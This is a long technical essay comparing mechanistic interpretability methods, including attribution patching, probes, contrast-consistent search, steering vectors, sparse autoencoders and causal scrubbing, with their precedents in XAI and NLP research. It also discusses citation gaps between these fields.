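Researchers had a good reason not to adopt integrated gradients in full. If only one component moves, adding up the slopes along its path gives the total change in $m$. Activation patching measures that change exactly in a single run, so averaging dozens of gradients to get the same number would waste computation. Integrated gradients is efficient for inputs because all the pixels move along one path together, so between 20 and 300 gradient calculations are enough to score every pixel. A researcher could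 move all the components together too, but the scores would no longer measure the effect of changing each one alone.

The older literature was still worth reading on how gradient attribution goes wrong where a model's output barely changes with its input. *Investigating Saturation Effects in Integrated Gradients* (2020), for example, examines how these flat regions influence the scores even after the gradients are averaged.

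### Dividing the credit

MI researchers often treat activation patching as the correct answer that methods needing less compute try to approximate. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, call it the "gold-standard causal metric". This is reasonable for finding out what happens when one component changes, but less so for finding out how much of a behaviour each component is responsible for.

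Sundararajan and colleagues give an example that applies just as well to components. Suppose that $m$ is the smaller of two activations, both of which are 0 on the corrupted prompt. On the clean prompt they are 1 and 3, so $m$ rises from 0 to 1. Four methods divide up this increase in four ways:

| Method | First component | Second component | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patching clean into corrupted | 0 | 0 | 0 |
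| Patching corrupted into clean (size of the drop) | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Integrated gradients | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Shapley values | ½ | ½ | 1 |

The attributions from integrated gradients and Shapley values always add up to the total change in the output, a property that Sundararajan and colleagues call completeness. The effects measured by patching may not. Sundararajan and colleagues thought it somewhat subjective to prefer one of the two complete methods to the other, and the choice of direction in patching is somewhat subjective too.

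How much this matters depends on how strongly the components interact. In a study of gender bias in GPT-2, Vig and colleagues added up the separate effects of all the attention heads and found that the sum differed by at most 11.3% from the effect of changing every head at once. This suggests that interactions matter little in that case, but a circuit with backup heads could easily behave differently.

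### How AtP\* repairs attribution patching

Kramár and colleagues carried out the first systematic study of how well attribution patching works. They mainly patched corrupted activations into the clean run, which is the direction that gives a false zero in the toy example. They found two common reasons why the method overlooked important components.

Elhage and colleagues described saturation in attention, where the gradient is near zero for heads that put nearly all their attention on one position. Replacing the *query* such a head searches with, or one of the *keys* it searches over, might still send the attention somewhere else.

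They fix this by recomputing the softmax, the function that divides attention among the tokens, with the replacement query or key, and using the gradient only for the rest of the network. Doing this for all the queries and keys takes less computation than two extra runs of the model.

The other problem was cancellation between a component's direct and indirect effects. Suppose a component raises the metric by 10 directly but also causes a later layer to lower it by 8, for a true effect of 2. If the gradient estimate of that reduction is 9.9, the estimated total is only 0.1, and the component looks unimportant.

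GradDrop prevents this cancellation by recalculating the estimate once for each layer, blocking the gradient through that layer each time, and averaging the sizes of the results. Blocking the gradient through the layer that causes the cancellation reveals the direct effect. The method requires an extra backward pass for every layer.

AtP\* is attribution patching with both repairs. The researchers tested it on Pythia language models with 410 million to 12 billion parameters. In one pair of prompts, the model had to name the country that Barcelona or Beijing is in, and in another it had to keep track of who gave a drink to whom. They counted how many runs each method needed to find the most important components and confirm them by activation patching.

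Plain attribution patching beat every alternative tested, including patching components one at a time in random order and patching them in random groups. AtP\* did better still. On the city prompts with the largest model, most of the improvement for attention came from recomputing the softmax, while GradDrop recovered some of the most important neurons that the plain method had missed.

The methods were only somewhat less effective even when the two passages of text were unrelated. GradDrop was less useful over many prompts, because cancellations on one prompt tend not to recur on the next. For neurons in that setting, the researchers recommend the plain version.

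The study measured only whether the methods ranked components correctly, not whether they got the size of each effect right. On one task, AtP\* did noticeably worse when the researchers patched clean activations into the corrupted run, the direction Nanda's post had concentrated on. They had no satisfactory explanation for this. AtP\* can also still miss components, although the researchers provide a statistical test for bounding how important the missed ones are likely to be.

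Kramár and colleagues cite Pearl, Robins and Greenland, the gender-bias study, Geiger's work and the pruning papers. But they neither cite integrated gradients nor test it as an alternative, even though their softmax repair deals with the problem integrated gradients was invented to solve, and one of them had called it his favourite method of its kind. This is clearly a missing citation but not a reinvention, because their repair works differently and takes much less compute.

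In later MI research, Zhang and Wang corrected attribution patching to account for how quickly the slope changes, and compared the result with integrated gradients. On an eight-billion-parameter Llama model, applying the correction in several steps reduced the error of attribution patching by up to 82%. They found integrated gradients too slow to be practical on that model. On smaller models, the multi-step version matched or beat integrated gradients, in the hardest case with less than a third of the computation.

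They also found that most of the error arises in the rest of the network, not at the component itself. They criticize earlier fixes, including AtP\*, for accounting only for local curvature. That description doesn't quite fit AtP\*, which recomputes the softmax exactly and blocks gradients in later layers.

It is also unclear how often anyone needs their correction. For one component, the correction takes a forward pass and two backward passes, while activation patching gives the exact effect in a single forward pass. A researcher who suspects that a score is wrong could check it with activation patching instead, as Kramár and colleagues recommend.

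### What is identical and what is new

Activation patching is the indirect effect from mediation analysis, up to the choice of metric. The gradient estimate of zero ablation is gradient times input, applied to an activation. In both cases, the mechanistic interpretability formula came years later and differs only in notation.

Using matched prompts is a bigger change than it appears from the formulas. Hiding the word "keys" shows only that the word matters, because it removes the subject's meaning and the fact that it is a noun, as well as its number. Replacing "keys" with "key" changes the number and leaves nearly everything else in place. As Nanda explains, the parts of the model that recognise English, or work out that a verb should come next, behave the same way on both prompts, so the comparison excludes them. Neither occlusion maps nor gradient times input has an equivalent.

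Compared with the saliency methods of XAI, activation patching is new in scoring components and using matched inputs. But Vig and colleagues, who were NLP researchers, did both in 2020. The MI community inherited the method and made more modest but useful improvements. It added a gradient estimate for swaps between matched prompts, explained clearly what each direction of patching can detect, and carefully studied when the estimate fails. Researchers have since extended the estimate to the connections between components.

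MI researchers have cited earlier work better than the general charge implies. Apart from the slip in Nanda's guide, the main MI papers on patching credit their predecessors in NLP. They overlooked, for a time or altogether, work on pruning and input attribution, which are not the subjects of the loudest complaints. NLP researchers can fairly claim to have been first on patching, but XAI researchers have more reason to complain about citations.

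## Comparing the methods: probes, concept directions and sparse dictionaries

Ablation and patching change a model's activations, while probes, concept directions and sparse dictionaries mainly read them. These three methods treat an activation as a point in a space with hundreds or thousands of dimensions and look for meaningful directions in that space. As before, $h$ is an activation and $m$ is a number computed from the model's output.

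### From sentence vectors to truth probes

A linear probe for a yes-or-no property calculates

$$p(h) = \sigma(w \cdot h + b)$$

where $\sigma$ turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. Training adjusts the direction $w$ and the number $b$ until the probabilities match the researcher's labels, and leaves the model itself alone. Statisticians call this logistic regression.

Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, suggests that the first probing studies in NLP were two papers from 2015, by Köhn and by Gupta and colleagues, who trained classifiers on vectors for single words. Ettinger, Elgohary and Resnik (2016), in *Probing for semantic evidence of composition by means of simple classification tasks*, then tested whether vectors for whole sentences record who did what to whom. In one test, every sentence contained the word "school", and a logistic regression predicted whether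 the school was doing something or having something done to it. It was right 91% of the time on vectors from a model that processes words in order, but did no better than chance on averages of word vectors, which ignore order. Ettinger and colleagues credited Gupta's paper and neuroscientists who decode brain activity with classifiers.

In the same month, Adi, Kermany and colleagues (2016), in *Fine-grained Analysis of Sentence Embeddings Using Auxiliary Prediction Tasks*, trained classifiers to predict a sentence's length, its words and their order. Their classifier sorted averages of word vectors into eight length groups with up to 65% accuracy, compared with 20% for always guessing the most common group, even though averaging would seem to remove any record of the number of words. Word vectors point in many directions and partly cancel out, so the average of many tends to be shorter than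 the average of a few. The result is a good warning about probes because the classifier found information that was there only as a side effect of averaging.

Two months later, Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, attached probes to every layer of image classifiers and compared them to thermometers placed around a room. They used the formula above, extended from two classes to many. In ResNet-50, a probe on the raw image got the label wrong 99% of the time, and a probe near the end of the network 31%. Belinkov says that probing, from which the disputed methods descend, arose concurrently in vision and NLP.

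By 2023, several groups were using probes to look for a direction that separates true statements from false ones. Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, studied Llama 2 models with simple statements such as "The city of Chicago is in Canada". They cite Alain and Bengio for the standard probe, but preferred one that needs no training. If $\mu^+$ and $\mu^-$ are the average activations on true and false statements, its direction is

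$$w = \mu^+ - \mu^-$$

They call this mass-mean probing. When the new statements resemble the old ones, they improve the classifier by multiplying $w$ by $\Sigma^{-1}$, the inverse of the covariance matrix, which corrects for how the activations vary within each group. Although they gave an old calculation a new name, they say in the same sentence that it coincides with linear discriminant analysis, and they cite Fisher's 1936 paper.

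The best direction for reading a property from a model's activations can be a poor one for changing that property. Suppose the average activation is (1, 0) for true statements and (−1, 0) for false ones, and that a statement's topic moves its activation a long way along (1, 1). The best classifier will use a direction close to (1, −1), because changes of topic then cancel out. But to make the model treat a false statement as true, a researcher should push its activation along (1, 0), the direction from the false average to the true one. Marks and Tegmark found that difference-in-means probes generalised about as well as the other probes they tested, and that their directions had more influence on the model's output.

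The experiments had changed more than the formula:

- **Other kinds of statement.** The researchers checked whether a probe trained on one dataset worked on others, including negated statements. In the 13-billion-parameter model, statements of the form "x is larger than y" and "x is smaller than y" separated into true and false along opposite directions. In the 70-billion-parameter model they shared a direction.
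- **Probable text.** A model expects "France" after "The city of Paris is not in", so for negated statements the likelier text tends to be false. The correlation between truth and the larger model's log probability was −0.63 for negated statements about cities and −0.89 for negated translations. A probe that works on these statements can't just be detecting plausible text.
- **Interventions.** The researchers used activation patching to find out where to look, crediting Vig, Geiger and Meng among others, and then altered activations along the truth direction. The model began to treat false statements as true, and the reverse.

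The interventions address Belinkov's complaint that probes reveal only correlations. Saphra and Wiegreffe point out that NLP researchers had already used interventions for this purpose, so the progress here is mainly in the careful choice of statements and in the subject, which is important to anyone worried about models that deceive people.

A probe also can't explain why a model has a truth direction. Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025), in *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, propose one reason. In ordinary text, true statements tend to appear near other true statements, so a model that tracks truth can predict what comes next more accurately. They trained a one-layer toy Transformer on data with this pattern. It memorised individual facts within a few steps, and only much later learned to separate true from false along a line. Ravfogel was one of the NLP researchers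 who complained in 2023 that MI researchers were repeating published work.

### Contrast-consistent search

Most probes need labels, but people can't label answers to questions that no human can answer. In *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022) therefore tried to find a truth direction without labels. One of them argued in a forum post on the paper's place in alignment research that unsupervised methods scale better than supervised ones and might recover a model's superhuman beliefs.

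Their method, contrast-consistent search (CCS), has three steps:

1. Turn each question into a pair of statements, such as "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No".
2. Record the model's activations $h^+$ and $h^-$ on the two statements. From each, subtract the average for all the "Yes" or all the "No" statements, so that a probe can't simply detect the last word.
3. Train a linear probe $p$ on the pairs to minimise

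$$\big[p(h^+) - (1 - p(h^-))\big]^2 + \min\{p(h^+),\, p(h^-)\}^2$$

The first term penalizes inconsistency. If the probe gives "Yes" a 0.9 probability of being true, it should give "No" 0.1. The second penalizes uncertainty. Without it, a probe that assigned 0.5 to every answer would have zero loss. If the probe gives 0.9 to "Yes" and 0.2 to "No", the terms are 0.01 and 0.04, for a total of 0.05. Assigning 0.5 to both gives a total of 0.25.

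Burns and colleagues tested CCS on ten datasets. Its accuracy, averaged over five models, was 71.2%, compared with 67.2% for the models' own answers after calibration and 83.7% for a logistic regression trained with labels. They also put a list of absurdly wrong answers in front of the questions. For the model most affected, UnifiedQA, the accuracy of its own answers fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, while that of CCS rose slightly from 82.1% to 83.8%. The model's activations seem to have encoded correct answers that it did not output, but they acknowledged that a list of correct answers had a similar effect, so the wrong answers may have lowered its accuracy merely because the list was strange.

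Casper was right to say in *EIS V* that CCS is a kind of probing, and he suggested calling it "contrastive probing". CCS uses the same function of the activations as logistic regression, and Burns and colleagues themselves call the result "a lightweight probe". CCS differs in its training signal, which comes from the logical relation between yes and no answers instead of from labels.

He was also right about the citations. The paper's method is a probe, so it should have cited Ettinger, Adi, Alain and Bengio, and Belinkov's survey of probing, but none of them appear in its references. The references do include Fisher's 1936 paper, and the related work section covers prompting and truthfulness.

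He also objected to the word "unsupervised", preferring "self-supervised" because the pairs supply the training signal. This objection is weaker but has some merit. CCS also has a practical limitation, since it sorts statements into two groups without identifying which is true. To measure accuracy, Burns and colleagues used whichever assignment scored higher, which requires labels. In an appendix, they described a way to identify the false group without labels. Two statements from different groups can't both be true, so joining them with "and" makes a false statement, and the group CCS puts it in is the false one. Bashkansky, Loughridge and Tang later used this kind of logic in *Surely You're Lying, Mr. Model* to make CCS fully unsupervised.

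The CCS paper compares CCS with a simpler method that doesn't train a probe. This method subtracts $h^-$ from $h^+$ for every pair and takes the direction along which the differences vary most. It scored 70.1%, about one percentage point less than CCS. The paper describes it as similar in spirit to a 2016 paper by Bolukbasi and colleagues on gender bias in word vectors, except that it needs no labels. Most of the benefit of CCS seems to have come from using contrast pairs rather than from the new loss function.

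*Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2023) later exposed a more serious problem by showing that in some settings unsupervised methods find a prominent feature that has nothing to do with what the model knows. This can happen because the loss depends only on whether the probe's answers are consistent and confident. A probe could track any yes-or-no fact about a question, such as whether it mentions bananas, by giving 1 to the "Yes" statement and 0 to the "No" statement if the fact holds, and the reverse if it doesn't. These answers would be perfectly consistent and confident, so the loss would be zero. A linear probe can learn this rule only if the model's activations encode the rule's output along some direction, but the objective doesn't favour truth over such a rule.

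Reading about probes might have led Burns and colleagues to run more checks, since Adi and colleagues had shown in 2016 that a probe can succeed for a surprising reason. But it might not have prevented this problem, which arose because CCS used no labels. Early NLP probes did use them, and the labels at least specified the property to look for. Later papers soon supplied the missing citations. Farquhar and colleagues cited Alain and Bengio within a year, and *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) cites them when it describes CCS as training a linear probe.

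### Concept vectors and steering vectors

NLP researchers were doing arithmetic with directions long before anyone steered a language model. In 2013, Mikolov and colleagues used word2vec to show that subtracting the vector for "man" from the vector for "king" and adding the vector for "woman" gives a result close to the vector for "queen". In 2016, Bolukbasi and colleagues found a gender direction from pairs such as "she" and "he", then removed it from the vectors of words that should be gender-neutral. Saphra and Wiegreffe think this tradition clearly influenced steering vectors.

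XAI researchers developed a version for images. Been Kim and colleagues introduced concept activation vectors in 2018 to test, for example, whether an image classifier relies on stripes to recognise zebras. They collected pictures of striped things and a random set of other pictures, then trained a linear classifier to distinguish the two sets using the activations in one layer. The concept vector $v$ is perpendicular to the classifier's boundary and points towards the striped side, so it is the $w$ of a linear probe.

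They then used the vector to ask how the network's output would respond if an activation became very slightly more stripy:

$$\lim_{\varepsilon \to 0} \frac{m(h + \varepsilon v) - m(h)}{\varepsilon} = v \cdot \frac{\partial m}{\partial h}$$

Here $m$ is the score for "zebra". Their final measure is the share of zebra pictures for which this number is positive. They repeated the procedure with many random sets of pictures to guard against meaningless directions.

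A steering vector does the same thing with a step big enough to change what the model writes. The researcher adds a multiple of the vector to the activations while the model runs:

$$h \leftarrow h + \alpha v$$

Subramani, Suresh and Peters used the name "steering vector" in a 2022 NLP paper. They used optimisation to find each vector that would make GPT-2 produce a chosen sentence. In 2023, Alexander Turner and colleagues in the AI safety community found a method that needed less computation. They ran the model on two contrasting prompts, such as "Love" and "Hate", and subtracted one set of activations from the other. Other researchers soon averaged this difference over many pairs, which gives the same formula as Marks and Tegmark's $\mu^+ - \mu^-$.

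| | Concept activation vector | Steering vector from contrasts |
|---|---|---|
| Examples | Concept pictures and random pictures | Prompts with opposite properties |
| Direction | At right angles to a classifier's boundary | Difference between activations or their averages |
| Use | Measure the slope of $m$ along $v$ | Add $\alpha v$ and let the model continue |
| Typical purpose | Explain a classification | Change a model's behaviour |

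For a small $\alpha$, the two uses are mathematically linked:

$$m(h + \alpha v) - m(h) \approx \alpha \, v \cdot \frac{\partial m}{\partial h}$$

The concept score is thus a gradient estimate of the effect of steering, just as attribution patching is a gradient estimate of activation patching. Both estimates can go wrong for the same reason when the step is large. The concept vector and the steering vector can also point in different directions. In the truth and topic example, the concept vector would point roughly along (1, −1) and the steering vector along (1, 0).

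Steering therefore has a different purpose, and the method of finding the vector that takes less computation suits it well. The charge of renaming hardly applies, because "steering vector" was already a name in NLP and Turner and colleagues presented their method as an alternative to the learned vectors of the earlier paper. Their method is mathematically closer to work in XAI, though, and somebody who searches only for "steering" could easily miss that work.

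### From sparse coding to sparse autoencoders

A probe looks for a property that the researcher has chosen. A sparse dictionary is supposed to reveal properties that nobody thought of.

The method comes from research on vision. In 1996, Bruno Olshausen and David Field asked why cells in the first visual area of the brain respond to short edges at particular angles. They cut small patches out of natural photographs and looked for a dictionary $D$ that could rebuild each patch from a few entries. If $x$ is a patch and $a$ is the list of coefficients, they minimised

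$$\lVert x - D a \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i S(a_i)$$

The first term measures how badly the sum of entries matches the patch. The second penalises nonzero coefficients, and $\lambda$ sets how heavily. They tried several penalties $S$, including the absolute value. The learned dictionary consisted largely of short edges at various angles, much like the ones that excite those brain cells.

A standard SAE from 2023 minimises

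$$\lVert h - (D a + b_d) \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i \lvert a_i \rvert, \qquad a = \text{ReLU}(W h + b_e)$$

With the absolute value as the penalty, the two objectives are the same except for the constants $b_d$ and $b_e$ and a rule that coefficients can't be negative. The methods differ mainly in how they compute the coefficients. Olshausen and Field solved a separate optimisation problem for each patch, whereas an SAE has an encoder, the matrix $W$, that calculates all the coefficients in one step. This makes it practical to process billions of activations.

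The encoder computes each coefficient separately, so it can report features that aren't there. Suppose the dictionary contains the directions (1, 0) and (0.8, 0.6), and the activation is exactly (1, 0). Sparse coding chooses the coefficients together, so it uses only the first direction, which already accounts for the whole activation. An encoder that takes the dot product of the activation with each direction gets 1 and 0.8, and so reports a second feature by mistake. Subtracting 0.8 from both removes the false feature but shrinks the first coefficient to 0.2. With only two entries, training can find a better $W$ that avoids the problem, but some interference is hard to prevent when the dictionary has many more entries than the activation has dimensions.

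Trenton Bricken and colleagues at Anthropic saw an advantage in using a weaker encoder. A more powerful optimiser, run separately on each activation, might find features that the model itself can't extract. An encoder is about as powerful as one layer of the model, so the model can probably use the features it finds. This is a sensible reason to choose an encoder, though it doesn't guarantee that the model does use a given feature.

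Saphra and Wiegreffe classify SAEs as unsupervised probes. This is accurate for the encoder, because each row of $W$ is a linear detector followed by a cutoff. But the classification leaves out the dictionary, which has to reconstruct the whole activation, which no ordinary probe does.

After Olshausen and Field's work but before the SAEs of 2023, NLP researchers applied sparse dictionaries to language. In 2015, Manaal Faruqui and colleagues turned ordinary word vectors into much longer vectors of mostly zeros, and people found the individual dimensions easier to interpret. Sanjeev Arora and colleagues argued in 2016 that the vector of a word like "tie" is a weighted sum of vectors for its meanings (clothing, a drawn match and so on), and used sparse coding to recover them. Unlike these methods, SPINE, published in 2018, used a trained encoder, as part of a sparse autoencoder designed to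 make word vectors interpretable.

Unlike word vectors, which are the same in every sentence, a Transformer's activations depend on context. In 2021, Zeyu Yun and colleagues, including Olshausen, applied sparse coding to these activations in BERT. They found directions for particular senses of a word, mostly in early layers, and for longer patterns in later ones. Their paper's title describes an activation as a "linear superposition" of factors.

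Two papers then made the method popular in MI in 2023. In one, Hoagy Cunningham and colleagues trained SAEs on small Pythia language models. They had a language model write an explanation of each feature, then use the explanation to predict when the feature would be active. By this test, SAE features were easier to explain than single neurons or the directions found by older statistical methods. On a task where a Pythia model has to work out which person in a sentence receives something, the researchers could also change the model's answer by patching fewer features than the older methods required.

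Bricken and colleagues studied a one-layer Transformer with 512 neurons. They focused on a dictionary of 4,096 features, including ones for Arabic script, DNA sequences and base64-encoded text. When they artificially activated the Arabic script feature, the model wrote in Arabic script. They also reported feature splitting, which Sharkey later counted among the method's problems.

| Work | What it decomposed | How it found the coefficients |
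|---|---|---|
| Olshausen and Field, 1996 | Patches of photographs | Optimisation for each patch |
| Faruqui and colleagues, 2015 | Word vectors | Optimisation for each word |
| Arora and colleagues, 2016 | Word vectors | Optimisation for each word |
| SPINE, 2018 | Word vectors | Trained encoder |
| Yun and colleagues, 2021 | BERT activations | Optimisation for each activation |
| Cunningham and colleagues, 2023 | Pythia activations | Trained encoder |
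| Bricken and colleagues, 2023 | Neurons of a one-layer Transformer | Trained encoder |

By 2021, researchers had used a trained encoder on word vectors and a sparse dictionary on a Transformer, in separate projects. Combining the two methods was a modest technical step. The 2023 papers contributed more by measuring how interpretable the features were and by intervening on them to see what the model would do. Later results were less favorable on whether the features beat simpler tools at practical tasks.

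Of all the methods in dispute, sparse dictionaries have perhaps the longest history outside MI, and the two papers that popularised them in MI acknowledged it. Cunningham and colleagues named Yun's paper as one of the few earlier attempts to apply the method to a pre-trained model. Bricken and colleagues put the established name, "dictionary learning", in their title and described the SAE as a weak form of it.

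### Is superposition just entanglement?

MI researchers turned to sparse dictionaries because of superposition. In a heading in *EIS V*, Casper made one of his broadest claims, equating both superposition and polysemanticity (when a neuron responds to several unrelated things) with entanglement. Besides the work of Bengio and Arora, he pointed to Thorpe's 1989 study of "distributed coding" and a 2019 paper by Losch and colleagues on "semantic bottlenecking", a way to add a disentangled layer to a network.

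Researchers on disentanglement usually start from a few underlying factors that generate the data, such as the position, colour and lighting of an object in a picture. They want to train a model in which each factor has its own coordinate. Suppose there are two factors, $z_1$ and $z_2$, and a network stores them in two neurons like this:

$$h = (z_1 + z_2,\; z_1 - z_2)$$

Both neurons respond to both factors, so they are entangled, and an MI researcher would call them polysemantic. Casper equates these two terms, and that holds here. But the factors are not in superposition, because there are as many dimensions as factors. Adding the two neurons' activations and halving the sum recovers $z_1$.

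Superposition requires more features than dimensions. Suppose a network has to store two features in a single number, $h = z_1 - z_2$, where each feature is either 0 or 1. It then tries to recover them with

$$\hat z_1 = \text{ReLU}(h), \qquad \hat z_2 = \text{ReLU}(-h)$$

| $z_1$ | $z_2$ | $h$ | Recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0, 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1, 0 |
| 0 | 1 | −1 | 0, 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0, 0 (wrong) |

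The network fails only when both features are present. If each appears independently in 1% of inputs, this happens in one input in 10,000. If the network used its one number for the first feature alone, it would miss the second in one input in 100. Using the number for both is better as long as the features are rare.

This is the smallest case of the model in *Toy Models of Superposition*, which Elhage and colleagues at Anthropic published in 2022. They trained small networks to squeeze a list of features $z$ into fewer dimensions and reconstruct it:

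$$h = Wz, \qquad \hat z = \text{ReLU}(W^\top h + b)$$

"Toy Models of Superposition" controlled how often each feature was active and how much it counted towards the loss. Without a ReLU, a network kept the most important features, one for each dimension, and dropped the rest. With a ReLU, it did much the same when features were active most of the time. When features were rarely active, it began to store more of them than it had dimensions, and the change could be abrupt for a given feature. The stored features often settled into regular shapes, such as pairs pointing in opposite directions, triangles and pentagons. In another experiment, a network computed the absolute values of more features than it had neurons.

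Casper's better precedents are therefore the ones that don't use the word "entanglement". Thorpe had, by his own description, studied how a representation can hold more concepts than it has dimensions, and Arora and colleagues had a similar theory of word vectors. Engineers also knew from compressed sensing that a few measurements can be enough to recover a long signal that is mostly zeros. So the idea that a representation can hold more features than it has dimensions was old. Elhage and colleagues showed when a network will learn to do this in ordinary training, how this depends on how rare and important the features are, and how the network arranges them. Theories of entanglement were not designed to answer those questions.

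The toy experiments don't establish that language models work the same way. The researchers chose the features and made most of them independent, whereas nobody has a list of a language model's features to check results against. The success of SAEs is some evidence for superposition, but an SAE will produce a sparse dictionary whether or not the hypothesis is true.

In 2019, Francesco Locatello and colleagues in the older field proved that no unsupervised method can be guaranteed to recover the underlying factors without assumptions about the model or the data, because many different mixtures of the factors fit the data equally well. SAEs rely on the assumption that only a few features are active at a time. Where that is false, a dictionary could reconstruct activations accurately from a few entries and still list the wrong features.

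## What the separation cost

Critics say that MI papers often missed earlier work and that this did harm. Little direct measurement supports either claim. The evidence consists of a few counts that researchers made for other purposes and a few cases that can be traced in detail.

### Counting papers and citations

Saphra and Wiegreffe say that MI guides often start the literature in 2021 or 2022, and they give three examples. One is a podcast interview with Nanda and another is by Nanda alone. His guides are popular, so a gap in them probably reached many newcomers. But three examples, two of them from one person, are too few to show how common the gap is.

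Saphra's count covers every paper at ICML 2020, whatever its subject, and references to computer vision far outnumber references to NLP. This helps explain how somebody could train in machine learning at the time and read little NLP, and it suggests that MI researchers weren't unusual in this. It doesn't show what they cited once they started to study language models.

Kowalska and Kwaśnicka counted publications. Their searches of the Web of Science database found:

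| Search phrase | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Explainable artificial intelligence" | 934 | 1,274 | 1,963 |
| "Mechanistic interpretability" | 3 | 9 | 23 |

Keyword searches suggest that XAI was 85 times as large as MI in 2024, but Kowalska and Kwaśnicka warn that such counts can be wrong. These searches miss relevant papers that never use the search phrase, and academic databases don't list the blogs and forums where much of the work appeared. They also count papers that use the phrase for something else, such as models of how a tumour grows.

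The first problem is severe. Moshkovitz and colleagues classified about 117 of the 617 conference papers in their 2023 and 2024 sample (19%) as mechanistic interpretability. The Web of Science search found 32 papers for the same two years, so it must have missed most of mechanistic interpretability, at least in the broad sense of the term.

Forums also make any citation count less reliable. Saphra and Wiegreffe give no figures for how much MI research appeared only on forums before mid-2023, but the work most likely to lack references is probably also the hardest to find in a database.

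None of these counts tracks citations from one field to another. A proper test would check the reference lists of MI papers for earlier work on the same methods. It would also need a comparison group, such as papers by NLP researchers on similar topics, because all researchers miss some earlier work. Saphra and Wiegreffe cite no citation-network study of this kind and rely on examples and social media posts.

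### Causal abstraction and causal scrubbing

The best-documented omission is in Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing*, which appeared on the AI Alignment Forum in December 2022. It proposed a general way to test a hypothesis about how a network works. Atticus Geiger, Thomas Icard, Christopher Potts and others had been publishing on the same problem for about two years under the name causal abstraction.

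Geiger, Lu and colleagues (2021), in *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks*, explain their method with a network that adds three numbers. The hypothesis is that the network first adds $x$ and $y$, stores the sum at some location $L_1$, and then adds $z$. To test it, the researcher uses an interchange intervention:

1. Run the network on (1, 2, 3). The output is 6.
2. Run it on (4, 5, 6) and save the activation at $L_1$, which should represent 4 + 5 = 9.
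3. Run it on (1, 2, 3) again, but insert the saved activation. If the hypothesis is right, the output is now 9 + 3 = 12.

The hypothesised algorithm is a causal abstraction of the network if the two agree after every such swap, and the same holds for the place where the network stores $z$.

They tried this on two models that judge the logical relation between paired sentences containing phrases like "every baker" and "not every chair". A BERT model got 88% right, and its internal steps partly matched the logical rules behind the dataset. An older type of network got 46% right and showed no such match.

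Causal scrubbing also swaps activations, but it makes swaps that *shouldn't* change the output. If $L_1$ represents only the sum of the first two numbers, replacing its activation on (1, 2, 3) with its activation on (3, 0, 8) should leave the output at 6, because both sums are 3. For parts of the model that are unimportant under the hypothesis, the researcher also substitutes activations from a random input. The full algorithm works backwards from the output, makes all the permitted swaps at once, and measures how much of its performance the model keeps.

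Let $N$ be the network, $C$ the hypothesised algorithm, and $S_1$ the algorithm's variable for the sum. For inputs $a$ and $a'$, the interchange test is

$$N\big(a;\, L_1 \leftarrow L_1(a')\big) = C\big(a;\, S_1 \leftarrow S_1(a')\big)$$

and the scrubbing test is

$$N\big(a;\, L_1 \leftarrow L_1(a')\big) \approx N(a) \quad \text{whenever } S_1(a') = S_1(a)$$

For a single swap, the second test is a special case of the first, provided the algorithm and the network already give the same outputs. The complete methods differ more, and neither is simply stricter than the other. Causal scrubbing can send different inputs along different routes through the network, which produces combinations of activations that ordinary interchange interventions can't. But the useless hypothesis that every component matters and carries everything it receives passes causal scrubbing, because it permits no swaps.

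The related work section of the *Causal Scrubbing* post compares the method with causal tracing and several kinds of ablation, but not with causal abstraction. In February 2023, a team member explained under Casper's post that they had known Geiger's work but forgotten to cite it, and hoped that a forthcoming paper would fix this.

Redwood supplied the missing citations that April, within about four months of the post. In *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching*, Goldowsky-Dill, MacLeod and colleagues (2023) cite five papers from Geiger's group and explain how interchange interventions differ from their own, simpler version of causal scrubbing. The post and the paper share only one author, Goldowsky-Dill, but both came from Redwood.

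The missing citation hurt readers more than the team, who already knew the earlier work and so can't have repeated it by accident. People who learned of the idea from the forum post weren't directed to two years of earlier experiments, and safety researchers later had to work out for themselves how the methods were related.

One of the causal scrubbing researchers later asked whether they had needed to invent such a complicated recursive algorithm. He guessed that they had, because he didn't see how else to get a single number for a whole explanation. This is only partly convincing, since interchange interventions also yield a single number, the share of swaps on which the network and the algorithm agree. But early versions of that method changed one variable at a time, so some wrong hypotheses could pass. Redwood had a real improvement to offer on a method already close to its own.

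It also got useful results. When the team tested the standard account of induction heads in a two-layer model, it recovered only 35% of the heads' effect on performance. After they let the heads match three tokens in a row and made some other changes, it recovered 86%. In a similar study, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues raised the figure from 28.2% to 73.5%. They found that one of the heads also crudely copied words that had already appeared, because such words tend to come up again.

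The different names cause a smaller but more persistent problem. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) explains in an appendix that activation patching has also been called "causal tracing" and "interchange intervention". Causal scrubbing added the term "resampling ablation". A newcomer who searches for one of these terms can easily miss the papers that use the others. The field gained at least a common reference in 2025, when *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues) set out a theory that includes causal scrubbing among its methods.

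### Control tasks for probes

A more serious harm would be MI researchers having to relearn a lesson that NLP researchers had already learned, and probes are the obvious place to look for an example.

Suppose a probe labels each word in a sentence as a noun, a verb and so on. It may be reading the part of speech from the model's activations. Or it may recognise the word "cabinet" and have learned in its own training that "cabinet" is a noun, in which case its accuracy is little evidence that the model encodes parts of speech.

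Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a way to tell. They gave every word in the vocabulary a random label from the same set of 45. "Cabinet" might always count as an adverb, for example. The model can't have learned these labels, because the researchers had only just made them up, so a probe can predict them only by recognising each word and memorising its label. They then calculated

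$$\text{selectivity} = \text{accuracy on the real task} - \text{accuracy on the control task}$$

Here are three of their probes on ELMo, a language model from 2018:

| Probe | Part of speech | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer of 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer of 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

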